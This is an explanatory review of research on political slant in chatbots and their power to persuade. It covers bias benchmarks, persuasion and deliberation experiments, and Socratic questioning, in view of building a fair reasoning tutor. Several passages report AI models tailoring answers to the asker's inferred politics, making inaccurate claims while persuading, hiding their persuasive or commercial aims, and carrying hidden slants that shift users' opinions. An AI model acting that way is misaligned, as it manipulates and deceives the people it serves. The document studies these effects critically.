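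Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, a post on an education blog, objects that adding a slant to a question changes the question. One of OpenAI's charged border questions asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" and another asks why it doesn't use the military. Even an unbiased model would have to answer the two differently.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by making opposite requests on the same topic and comparing the two replies. It covers 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays and for evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%,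 Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

Anthropic separately counted refusals and replies that acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, more than any other model tested. Acknowledging them would matter in a tutor, because a model can be perfectly even-handed by writing an equally one-sided essay for each side.

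Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own replies as well as its competitors', so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample. The two graders agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

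Graders that agree may still share a bias. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three language-model judges gave average scores of +50 to a left-leaning text, −62 to a right-leaning one and +16 to a balanced one, where positive means left-leaning. The judges may misplace the centre, or the only balanced text may itself have leaned slightly left.

### Does the slant depend on the test?

Newer models differ in how often they present both sides of a political question. In June 2026, Kevin Schaul of *The Washington Post* published a test in which models had to answer political questions in no more than 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in more than 90%, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports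 that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest. A 30-word limit encourages a model to argue only one side, and a tutor that raises one point at a time is under similar pressure.

A model's slant can also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three tests. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved right, and across the six models these rightward shifts were eight times as large as the leftward ones. The paper's explanation is that models infer that a political questionnaire comes from someone on the left and adapt their answers to that person. But part of the pattern could also arise because a model that starts on the left has more room to move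 right.

Results from Switzerland give more reason to doubt that models have a fixed left-wing slant. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), 66 models answered a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and nine leading ones also voted on 48 real referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but the nine models' referendum votes clustered around the centre, and a model's position on one did not predict its position on the other. Two models voted No on 83 to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

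A tutor that objects more to changes than to existing policies could be unfair without leaning left or right. Where buses charge fares, it would raise more objections to making them free than to keeping the fares. A left-right questionnaire might never reveal this bias.

None of these tests asked a model to comment on a learner's argument. A model might write left-leaning answers and still mark right-leaning essays fairly, just as many teachers presumably mark fairly when they disagree with a student. Evidence of slant is therefore a reason to check a tutor's feedback. Whether slant changes users' opinions is a separate question.

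### Two essays on votes at 16

People disagree about lowering the voting age to 16, and it is easy to write arguments for and against it that have the same structure. The table shows one such pair, with the comments a fair tutor might make on each argument.

| | For votes at 16 | Against votes at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Anyone whom political decisions affect should have a vote. | Nobody who lacks experience of adult life should have a vote. |
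| Claim | Political decisions affect sixteen-year-olds. | Sixteen-year-olds lack experience of adult life. |
| Conclusion | Sixteen-year-olds should have a vote. | Sixteen-year-olds should not have a vote. |
| Praise | "You state your principle openly, so readers can test it." | "You state your principle openly, so readers can test it." |
| Objection | "Political decisions affect six-year-olds too. Should they vote?" | "Some thirty-year-olds have never had a job or paid rent. Should they lose the vote?" |
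| Request for evidence | "Which decisions affect sixteen-year-olds, and how?" | "Which experiences do sixteen-year-olds lack, and how do you know?" |
| Other side | "What would you say to someone who thinks voters need more experience?" | "What would you say to someone who thinks people deserve a say in what affects them?" |

Both arguments are valid, but each relies on a principle that is too broad. The first argument's principle implies that small children should have the vote, and the second's implies that some adults should lose it. The tutor finds the same fault in each and asks for the same amount of further work.

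A tutor that favoured votes at 16 might make all three criticisms of the opponent's essay but ask the supporter only for an example. Every comment would be sound, and neither pupil would have grounds to complain. The opponent might lose confidence in her view, while the supporter would miss the objection about six-year-olds and learn less about arguing.

A tutor can treat two essays equally and still comment more on one of them. If the opponent added that no country lets sixteen-year-olds vote, the tutor should tell her that Austria does, even though the supporter's essay needs no such correction. It is hard to agree on whether two essays are equally good. A person who cares more about having a say than about experience may sincerely find the first essay stronger, and so may the researcher who wrote the pair. Before anyone uses such a pair to judge a tutor, people on both sides of the question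 should agree that the essays are equally good.

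## How far does discussing an issue with a chatbot move opinions?

How much harm a tutor does by favouring one side depends partly on how much it sways learners. Experiments with adults suggest that chatbots sway many people's opinions, and that the size of the effect depends on the chatbot's instructions. In some experiments, researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds. In others, they gave it a hidden political slant or simply had people discuss an issue with it. An ordinary reasoning tutor isn't told to persuade, so the discussion experiments are the best guide to its effects. The persuasion experiments show how large those effects could become if a developer told the tutor to persuade.

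### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The discussions covered 707 issues, and each model was instructed to persuade the person of a set position. In the average condition, people ended 9.4 points closer to that position on a 100-point scale than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

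The researchers varied several features of the models to see which made them more persuasive. The table gives the approximate gain from each, in points on the same scale.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
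| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The reward model was like those developers use in preference training, but it predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind rather than how much people would like it. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

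Using personal information to tailor arguments, a common worry about AI persuasion, made little difference. The number of factual claims mattered much more, and each extra claim in a conversation added about 0.3 points. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts rather than validation. A tutor that knows a pupil well may therefore influence her less than one that gives her a long list of facts for one side.

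The most persuasive models were often less accurate. A model with web search, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling a Llama model to make up information produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion.

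Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with online workers, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI moved opinions on UK policies further than all three groups, beating the debaters by 4.6 points. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

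Participants in this study were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). If pupils are no better at this, few will notice when one of a tutor's many examples is wrong.

### Arguing people towards the middle

Other researchers have used persuasive chatbots to make people's views more moderate. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 American adults in early 2025. Participants rated their views on four divisive issues, such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, on an 11-point scale. Most then argued with GPT-4o-mini about the issue on which their view was most extreme, and the chatbot always took the other side. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's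 view and asked questions about it. A control group talked about firefighters.

Across both experiments, people who heard counterarguments moved closer to the midpoint than the control group did, by 0.27 standard deviations with the receptive version and 0.28 with the blunt one. This difference was not significant in the first experiment alone. The chatbot's manner made almost no difference to people's stances, but it did affect how they thought about disagreement. After talking with the receptive version, people felt warmer towards their opponents, admitted more readily that they might be missing something, and were more willing to talk to someone who disagreed.

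A reasoning tutor should aim for those effects, which is a good reason to make it receptive. But a gentle tutor's arguments can move learners' opinions as far as a blunt tutor's, so a tutor may be steering learners even when the conversation is pleasant.

In the first of two experiments in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans rated US support for Ukraine from 1 to 7, where 4 meant keeping support at its current level. Walter instructed GPT-4o to bring people to 4. After a conversation of up to six minutes, people who had talked with this chatbot had moved 0.39 points further towards the middle than people who had talked with a control chatbot. Most people in both groups did not change their answer.

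Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. The experiment therefore compared a moderating chatbot with a somewhat sycophantic one, which could exaggerate the moderating effect. The control's sycophancy probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15% with the moderating chatbot and stayed the same with the control.

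The second experiment, with 838 people, was about reducing immigration. Some talked with GPT-4o, some with a person who could earn a $1 bonus for changing their mind, and some read a list of arguments. All three groups moved towards the middle, and Walter found no significant difference between them. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of this movement might have happened anyway.

This result seems to conflict with the 2026 study, in which the AI was clearly more persuasive than human persuaders. A likely explanation is that Walter supplied the same arguments in all three conditions, which would have removed much of the AI's advantage in providing information. If so, a tutor's influence depends more on which arguments it gives than on how well it converses.

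### Chatbots with a hidden slant

A tutor may lean to one side even if nobody has told it to persuade anyone. Fisher, Feng and colleagues, in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied this with about 300 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They instructed one version of a chatbot to respond with a liberal bias, another with a conservative bias, and a third as a "neutral" American. Participants knew they were talking with an AI but did not know about these instructions.

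In one task, participants imagined being a mayor and divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. The task resembled tutoring because participants drafted a budget alone, received the chatbot's comments and could discuss the draft with it before settling on a final version. The table shows the change in each area's average share, in percentage points, when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party.

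| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved money away from their own party's usual priorities. The slanted chatbots' mix of persuasion techniques did not differ significantly from the neutral chatbot's, but they framed the budget differently, for example in how often they brought up fairness or security. A tutor could do the same with the bus essay by talking mostly about poverty or mostly about cost.

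In another task, participants discussed obscure political topics on which few people have firm opinions. Most began by asking the chatbot what the topic was, as a pupil starting an essay might. The slanted chatbots again moved opinions in several comparisons, even among people who had known nothing about the topic. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, partly because the neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position. A tutor told to be neutral may therefore still shift learners' opinions.

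About two-thirds of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, but noticing it did not significantly reduce its effect. People who said they knew more than most about AI were less affected in some comparisons. Commercial slants may be harder to spot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 22% of people noticed any bias when a chatbot promoted sponsored products, and 15% when it was also told to hide its intent.

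### Chatbots asked only to discuss

The DeliberationBench experiment by Hewitt and colleagues comes closest to ordinary tutoring, because its chatbots were not told to persuade or take a side. It covered 65 policy proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. Three-quarters of the 4,088 American participants were assigned to discuss one topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest talked with the same models about travel.

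The researchers encouraged the discussion group to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. The models' only instruction in these conversations was to keep their name and maker secret. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people felt that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions of US politics and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots.

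The discussion figure of 0.94 points out of 10 is not directly comparable to the 9.4 points out of 100 in the 2025 persuasion study, although the proportions are the same. The persuasion figure is a net shift towards one position, measured against a control group, whereas the discussion figure counts movement in either direction, including the small changes people make whenever they answer the same question twice. In their own comparison, Hewitt and colleagues found that the models' influence was modest next to that of models told to persuade.

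The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others. GPT-5 received lower ratings than the other models on most measures, such as how enjoyable its replies were, but it changed people's opinions about as much. If this also holds for tutors, a school that replaced one company's model with another's might see little change in the conclusions its pupils reach.

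In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students, all aged 21 or over, discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. They talked with GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models. When the chatbot gave one argument for and one against the student's view, 31% of students changed their stance, compared with 59% when it always disagreed and 33% when it always agreed. Only the difference between the balanced and disagreeing chatbots was statistically significant. Every student used a chatbot, so we can't tell how many would have changed their stance without one.

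### Is matching a deliberative poll a good sign?

Changing someone's opinion can be good or bad, so Hewitt and colleagues needed a way to tell the two apart. They chose deliberative polls as their standard because participants hear balanced information and opposing views, and so presumably change their minds mainly for good reasons. This standard also avoids having to decide in advance which policies are right. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if chatbots move opinions in the same direction as the polls did, this is some evidence that the chatbots' influence is good.

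The average change in opinion on each proposal was positively correlated with the change in four American polls from 2019 to 2023, both for US politics (p = 0.02) and for questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no evidence of a correlation among people who had talked about travel, so the correlation seems to come from discussing the proposals and not merely from using a chatbot.

However, a correlation shows only whether the proposals that gained the most support in the polls also gained the most with the chatbot. It does not detect a push that applies equally to all of them. The table gives changes in average support for three imaginary proposals.

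| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Cautious chatbot | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Enthusiastic chatbot | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Both chatbots have a correlation of 1 with the poll, but the enthusiastic one raises support for every proposal, including C, which became less popular after deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues would probably catch this, because they recommend investigating large differences on individual proposals and do not treat a perfect correlation as the goal.

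Averages can also hide how individual opinions change. A chatbot could match a poll's average change while driving supporters and opponents further apart, as the imaginary sycophantic tutor did.

The real results show some signs of such a difference. The spread of opinion fell in the US politics polls but not after the chatbot discussions. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican also narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but did not change significantly after the chatbot discussions (+0.03).

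Even if everyone had moved by the same amount in both settings, their reasoning could have differed. A person in a poll might become less keen on free buses after an economist explains the cost and a driver describes the crowding. Another might become less keen because a chatbot listed only disadvantages, or invented a city where the scheme had failed. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that models could move people in the right direction through faulty or one-sided arguments. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models spread true beliefs and represent different views fairly.

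A match could also mean that the chatbots and the polls share a bias. Experts choose what goes into a poll's briefings, and their choices might lean the same way as a model's training data. DeliberationBench is therefore more useful for detecting a possible problem than for ruling one out. If a model moved people in the opposite direction from the polls, that would be worth investigating, although the model may have had better or newer information.

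### Do warnings help?

Noticing a slant didn't seem to protect people in Fisher and colleagues' experiments, but a warning before the conversation might work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

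Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger warning that also described the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a 0-to-4 scale, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the lighter warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively.

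People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more. That would normally be a good sign when teaching reasoning, but here people were defending beliefs that most economists think are wrong. Warnings about bias can weaken good influence as well as bad. For example, a pupil who has heard that her tutor is biased against her family's politics might dismiss its correct statement that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism.

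Simply telling people that they are talking with an AI is less useful. EU law has required chatbot providers to do this since 2 August 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a persuasive chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Almost everyone knew that it was an AI anyway. A label might even make some people more receptive. According to Stanford University (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to opposing messages when told they came from AI, because they considered AI less biased than a person.

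A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Publishing a tutor's instructions could therefore help if they include an order to favour a side, but not if the model picked up its slant in training, because that slant wouldn't appear in them.

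### How long do the changes last?

The effects of a single conversation can last for weeks, but they shrink. In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Walter also found that people who had talked with the moderating chatbot were still closer to the middle than the control group a month later. He disguised the follow-up as an unrelated survey, so participants were less likely to give the answers they thought he wanted.

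In the longest follow-up, part of the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A brief conversation about free buses would probably have little effect on a pupil's opinion by the end of a school year. But a pupil may use a tutor every week, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations renew the effect or make it grow.

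The participants in these experiments were adults, so we can't tell from the results how far a sixteen-year-old's opinions would move. Pupils might be easier to influence if they know less about policy than these adults did. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But pupils who mainly want to finish an essay might be less attentive to a tutor's arguments than adults who were paid to discuss politics.

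## Can questions alone move a learner?

Readers of Plato have long doubted that Socratic questioning can teach reasoning without influencing learners' conclusions, and recent experiments with language models give them some support. Questioning can seem neutral because a tutor that only asks questions supplies no facts or arguments, which the most persuasive chatbots in the previous section's experiments largely relied on.

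### Did Socrates lead the slave boy?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy says to double the sides, and Socrates' questions show him that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine. Once he admits he is stuck, Socrates draws the diagonal and asks about the figure until the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has an area of eight square feet. Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions.

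But the boy never thinks of the diagonal. Socrates draws it and asks whether it cuts each square in half, so the boy has little to do but agree. Still, the boy doesn't have to take the answer on trust. He can count the half-squares himself, and he has already seen two plausible answers fail.

Socrates chose the questions, but the boy could check every step. This is good teaching in geometry, because all sound reasoning there leads to the same answer. On a contested question, sound reasoning may lead to different answers. Questions about cost might lead a pupil to oppose free buses, and questions about poverty might lead her to support them, even though she could check every step in either case.

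### Changing minds or guiding discovery

Psychotherapists have had a similar argument. In cognitive therapy, therapists often use questions to help patients examine the thoughts that distress them. In 1993 the psychologist Christine Padesky gave an address in London called *Socratic Questioning: Changing Minds or Guiding Discovery?*, and she looked back on it in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019). She contrasts therapists who use questions to correct a patient's thinking with those who use them to help patients evaluate it for themselves.

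Suppose a patient says she is a bad mother. A therapist who wants to change her mind might ask, "Didn't you help your son with his homework yesterday?", already knowing what answer he wants. A therapist guiding discovery might ask what she thinks a good mother does, and would have to be ready to hear about a real problem at home. Mollick (2021), in *Socratic Dialogue in Action-Packed CBT*, reports that Padesky later gave the two approaches different names. "Socratic questioning" gently leads patients to change unhelpful thoughts, while in "Socratic dialogue" the therapist does not lead them to a particular conclusion.

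LFTutor, which decides in advance that a text is fallacious, is on the mind-changing side of Padesky's distinction, and Maike is closer to the other side. But the distinction is about what the questioner is trying to do, and a tutor with no conclusion in mind can still ask questions that tend to push learners in one direction.

*The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a review, found little research on how well either approach works in therapy. That research suggested that Socratic questioning reduces depression from one session to the next, but no study had measured whether patients were better at the end of therapy.

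### What a question takes for granted

A question can influence people by presupposing something. "How would the city protect bus drivers from the extra crowding?" presupposes that free buses would be more crowded. A pupil can challenge the assumption, but she has to notice it first, and answering the question is easier.

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who heard that the cars "smashed" into each other gave an average estimate of about 41 miles per hour, compared with 34 for those who heard "hit". In a second experiment, more students in the "smashed" group later remembered broken glass, although the film showed none. These results show that a single word in a question can affect what people believe, though the beliefs were memories of an event rather than opinions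 about a policy.

Chatbots can also put a whole argument into a question. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a persuasive chatbot that conversed in Mandarin about AI's role in art, writing and study. It asked one participant whether relying on AI at any stage of writing would not gradually weaken writers' ability to engage with complex emotions, which amounts to asserting that it would. One version of the chatbot adapted to signals from participants' bodies. In the average conversation, 68% of this version's replies contained a question, compared with about 92% for the version without sensing. Participants rated the adaptive version as more persuasive, but the study could not establish whether asking fewer questions was the reason. Either way, the number of questions a tutor asks would be a poor indicator of whether it is arguing for a side.

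Even a question that presupposes nothing directs the learner's attention, as the one about lost fares did. A pupil with forty minutes left to finish her essay will probably improve whichever part the tutor asks about and leave the rest unchanged.

### Reasons people give themselves

Questions also make learners produce reasons, which can persuade them more than anything the tutor might say. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give short talks from a prepared outline, arguing for positions that differed from their own, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the assigned position than the listeners did. King and Janis later found that students who improvised a talk after reading a script changed their opinions more than students who read the script aloud. Thinking up the arguments seemed to matter more than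 saying them.

People may know best which arguments will convince them, and they are less likely to argue against their own. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research suggests self-persuasion produces stronger and more lasting changes than other people's arguments do, but that this advantage shrinks when people struggle to think of arguments.

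The direction of self-persuasion depends on which reasons the tutor asks for. A supporter of free buses who is asked "What would an opponent say?" builds the case against her own view, while one who is asked "Which families would benefit most?" extends the case she already has. A tutor that asked supporters the first question and asked opponents to extend their own case could move both groups against free buses without making any claim about them.

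People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate about it. People who listed reasons for their view did not become more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times in a paper published in 2021. Explaining a policy still lowered people's confidence in their understanding, but it did not moderate their views. A tutor that asks "How exactly would free buses reduce traffic?" may therefore make a pupil less sure that she understands the policy without changing her stance on it.

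Questions are also limited to drawing out reasons the learner can think of. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) discusses earlier experiments in which conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, the effect disappeared. This is only indirect evidence, because persuading without counterevidence isn't the same as asking questions. But a pupil who believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism probably needs to hear about the studies that looked for a link.

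### Arguing against your own side

Zhu and colleagues tested self-persuasion with a language model in an experiment published in May 2026. They had 527 American adults argue about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Most argued with GPT-5.1, which always took the opposite side from the one they had to defend. Some of these participants defended their own view, while others played devil's advocate, so the chatbot argued for what they really believed. A comparison group of 58 wrote an essay for or against their own view, without a chatbot.

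Participants who defended their own view moved about 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than the devil's advocates did, the opposite of what we would expect if self-persuasion were the stronger force. They also moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who defended their own view in an essay. Arguing with a chatbot did not increase the change for the devil's advocates, and they reported understanding the other side's perspective less well than people who had written the same kind of essay alone.

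Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a seemingly knowledgeable chatbot eloquently defend their real opinions discouraged the devil's advocates from reconsidering them. The task was also hard, or at least unwelcome, since 17% of them never argued against the chatbot. In an exploratory analysis, their general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose slightly in the two weeks after the first session, which might be a delayed benefit of the exercise. But about a third of participants did not return for the second session, so this needs a larger study.

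The chatbot made arguments of its own, so this was not a test of questions alone. It does suggest that hearing a good argument can move people more than having to invent one. It also suggests that a tutor offering debating practice should help with the case a pupil is trying to make. If a pupil who supports free buses is trying to write the best case against them, for example, the tutor should not answer it with the arguments she already believes.

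### Two minutes of Socratic dialogue

*Beyond argumentation* (2025), by the political economist José Ramón Enríquez, reports two experiments at Stanford that came closer to testing questions by themselves. They had 5,000 participants in total and took place on deliberation.io, an online platform for discussing public policy. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), Washington, D.C. also used the platform in city proceedings in July 2025, with an AI that holds Socratic dialogues with users.

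The first experiment was about whether Americans with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Braley (2025) sets out the conditions in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, the research team's registered plan:

- **Socratic dialogue:** a language model asked open questions about the participant's argument and gave no answers or opinions.
- **Reflective writing:** the participant wrote four or five sentences supporting her view, without AI.
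- **Emotional regulation:** a model asked how the participant felt about the issue and suggested ways to manage those feelings, such as looking at it from a neutral perspective.
- **Grammar correction:** a model corrected the participant's writing but did not comment on the argument.

The plan also included a group that waited two minutes, about as long as the researchers expected the dialogue or the writing to take. Participants rated their position on a scale from −5 to +5. Some could earn a bonus if their arguments were among the most thoughtful.

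The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than reflective writing, emotional regulation or grammar correction did. This kind of result needs a control group because people who give an extreme answer once often give a slightly less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between.

The second experiment, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements, compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more money to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which suggests that the change went beyond how they rated their own views. But grammar correction doesn't ask people to think about the issue, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of reflecting for a couple of minutes. The comparison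 with the reflective writing group in the first experiment is better evidence that the questions mattered.

The result is surprising because the dialogue asked people to argue for their own view, and they might have persuaded themselves into a more extreme one. Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts found that participants moderated because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. A likely explanation is that answering follow-up questions about an argument makes people notice who would disagree with it, whereas writing a paragraph in its favour doesn't. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, emphasize that the AI introduced no outside information. If so, people changed their positions using only what they already knew.

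### Who moved, and for how long?

The changes were largest on abortion, where supporters of the two parties had initially agreed most. They were concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their view, tended to follow cues from political elites, and had little contact with the other party.

These people may have had the most to gain from reflection, because they had never had to defend their views to anyone who disagreed. They may also have been the easiest to influence, whatever the AI asked them. Hess and McAvoy similarly found that students who expected to move towards their teacher's view were more likely to know little about politics. Many pupils writing a first essay on an unfamiliar policy would be in the same position.

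A month later, some effects had lasted and others hadn't, and there was little change on issues that participants had not discussed. That is disappointing for a reasoning tutor. Participants seem to have reconsidered one question without learning a general habit of considering other perspectives, which might have shifted their views on the other issues as well.

These findings show that a tutor can change people's stances on contested questions without asserting anything about them. They don't show whether the moderation was good for the participants, since moving to the middle is not in itself an improvement.

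### Seven minutes with an AI reflector

Li, Qian and colleagues (October 2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some reflected on a policy with AIR (AI Reflector), a chatbot running on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. Others wrote about the same questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three, without AI. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

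AIR had unusually strict instructions to stay neutral. It could not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticize the participant's stance, try to make anyone less extreme, or invent counterarguments just to be challenging. It could ask how the policy would work in practice and how someone with a different view might reason. It could also introduce one competing consideration directly, so it was not limited to questions. If participants asked for facts, it suggested they search for them.

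One participant rated the Medicaid requirement 5 out of 7, arguing that people who want help from the government should contribute to society. When AIR asked how this would work, the participant admitted to making "abstract arguments" and later remarked that health is the main source of wealth. AIR then asked how that fitted with requiring people to contribute, since they may need to be healthy before they can work. The participant called the problem "somewhat circular", told the group that the policy might be unfair to people with health problems, and gave it a final rating of 4.

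AIR took its question from the participant's own words, which is good Socratic practice. But it could also have asked whether people who can work should receive the same help if they choose not to. That question follows just as naturally from what the participant said, and it favors the opposite conclusion.

Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7 before the activity, after it, and again after the discussion. The table shows how much their ratings changed.

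| | AIR | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members during the discussion (points) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

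People who used AIR changed their minds earlier but not more overall. The video group caught up during the discussion, moving 0.70 points to the AIR group's 0.55. Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that AIR did not systematically steer people. They also found no difference in the direction of movement, which matters because groups can move equally far in different directions. On average, participants in all three conditions moved against the Medicaid requirement and facial recognition, and hardly moved on broadcasting.

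This is reassuring about AIR as preparation for discussion, but less so about a tutor that a pupil uses alone. She may hand in her essay straight after talking to it, with no classmates to supply the other arguments. The relevant figures for her are those from before the discussion, when AIR users had moved 0.18 points more than people who had watched a video. Some of that difference may not have come from AIR's questions, because AIR users were also more likely to look up information elsewhere.

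All three kinds of group converged, and the narrowing was greatest after AIR. Li and colleagues report no test of whether the differences between the three kinds of group could be due to chance. Convergence also depended on members' initial views. When all three members had started on the same side, discussion made them more extreme in every condition, including AIR.

Writing alone lowered people's ratings of their own understanding but left them with slightly more extreme views than the video did. As in Crawford and Ruscio's experiments, people who realized how little they understood did not become more moderate.

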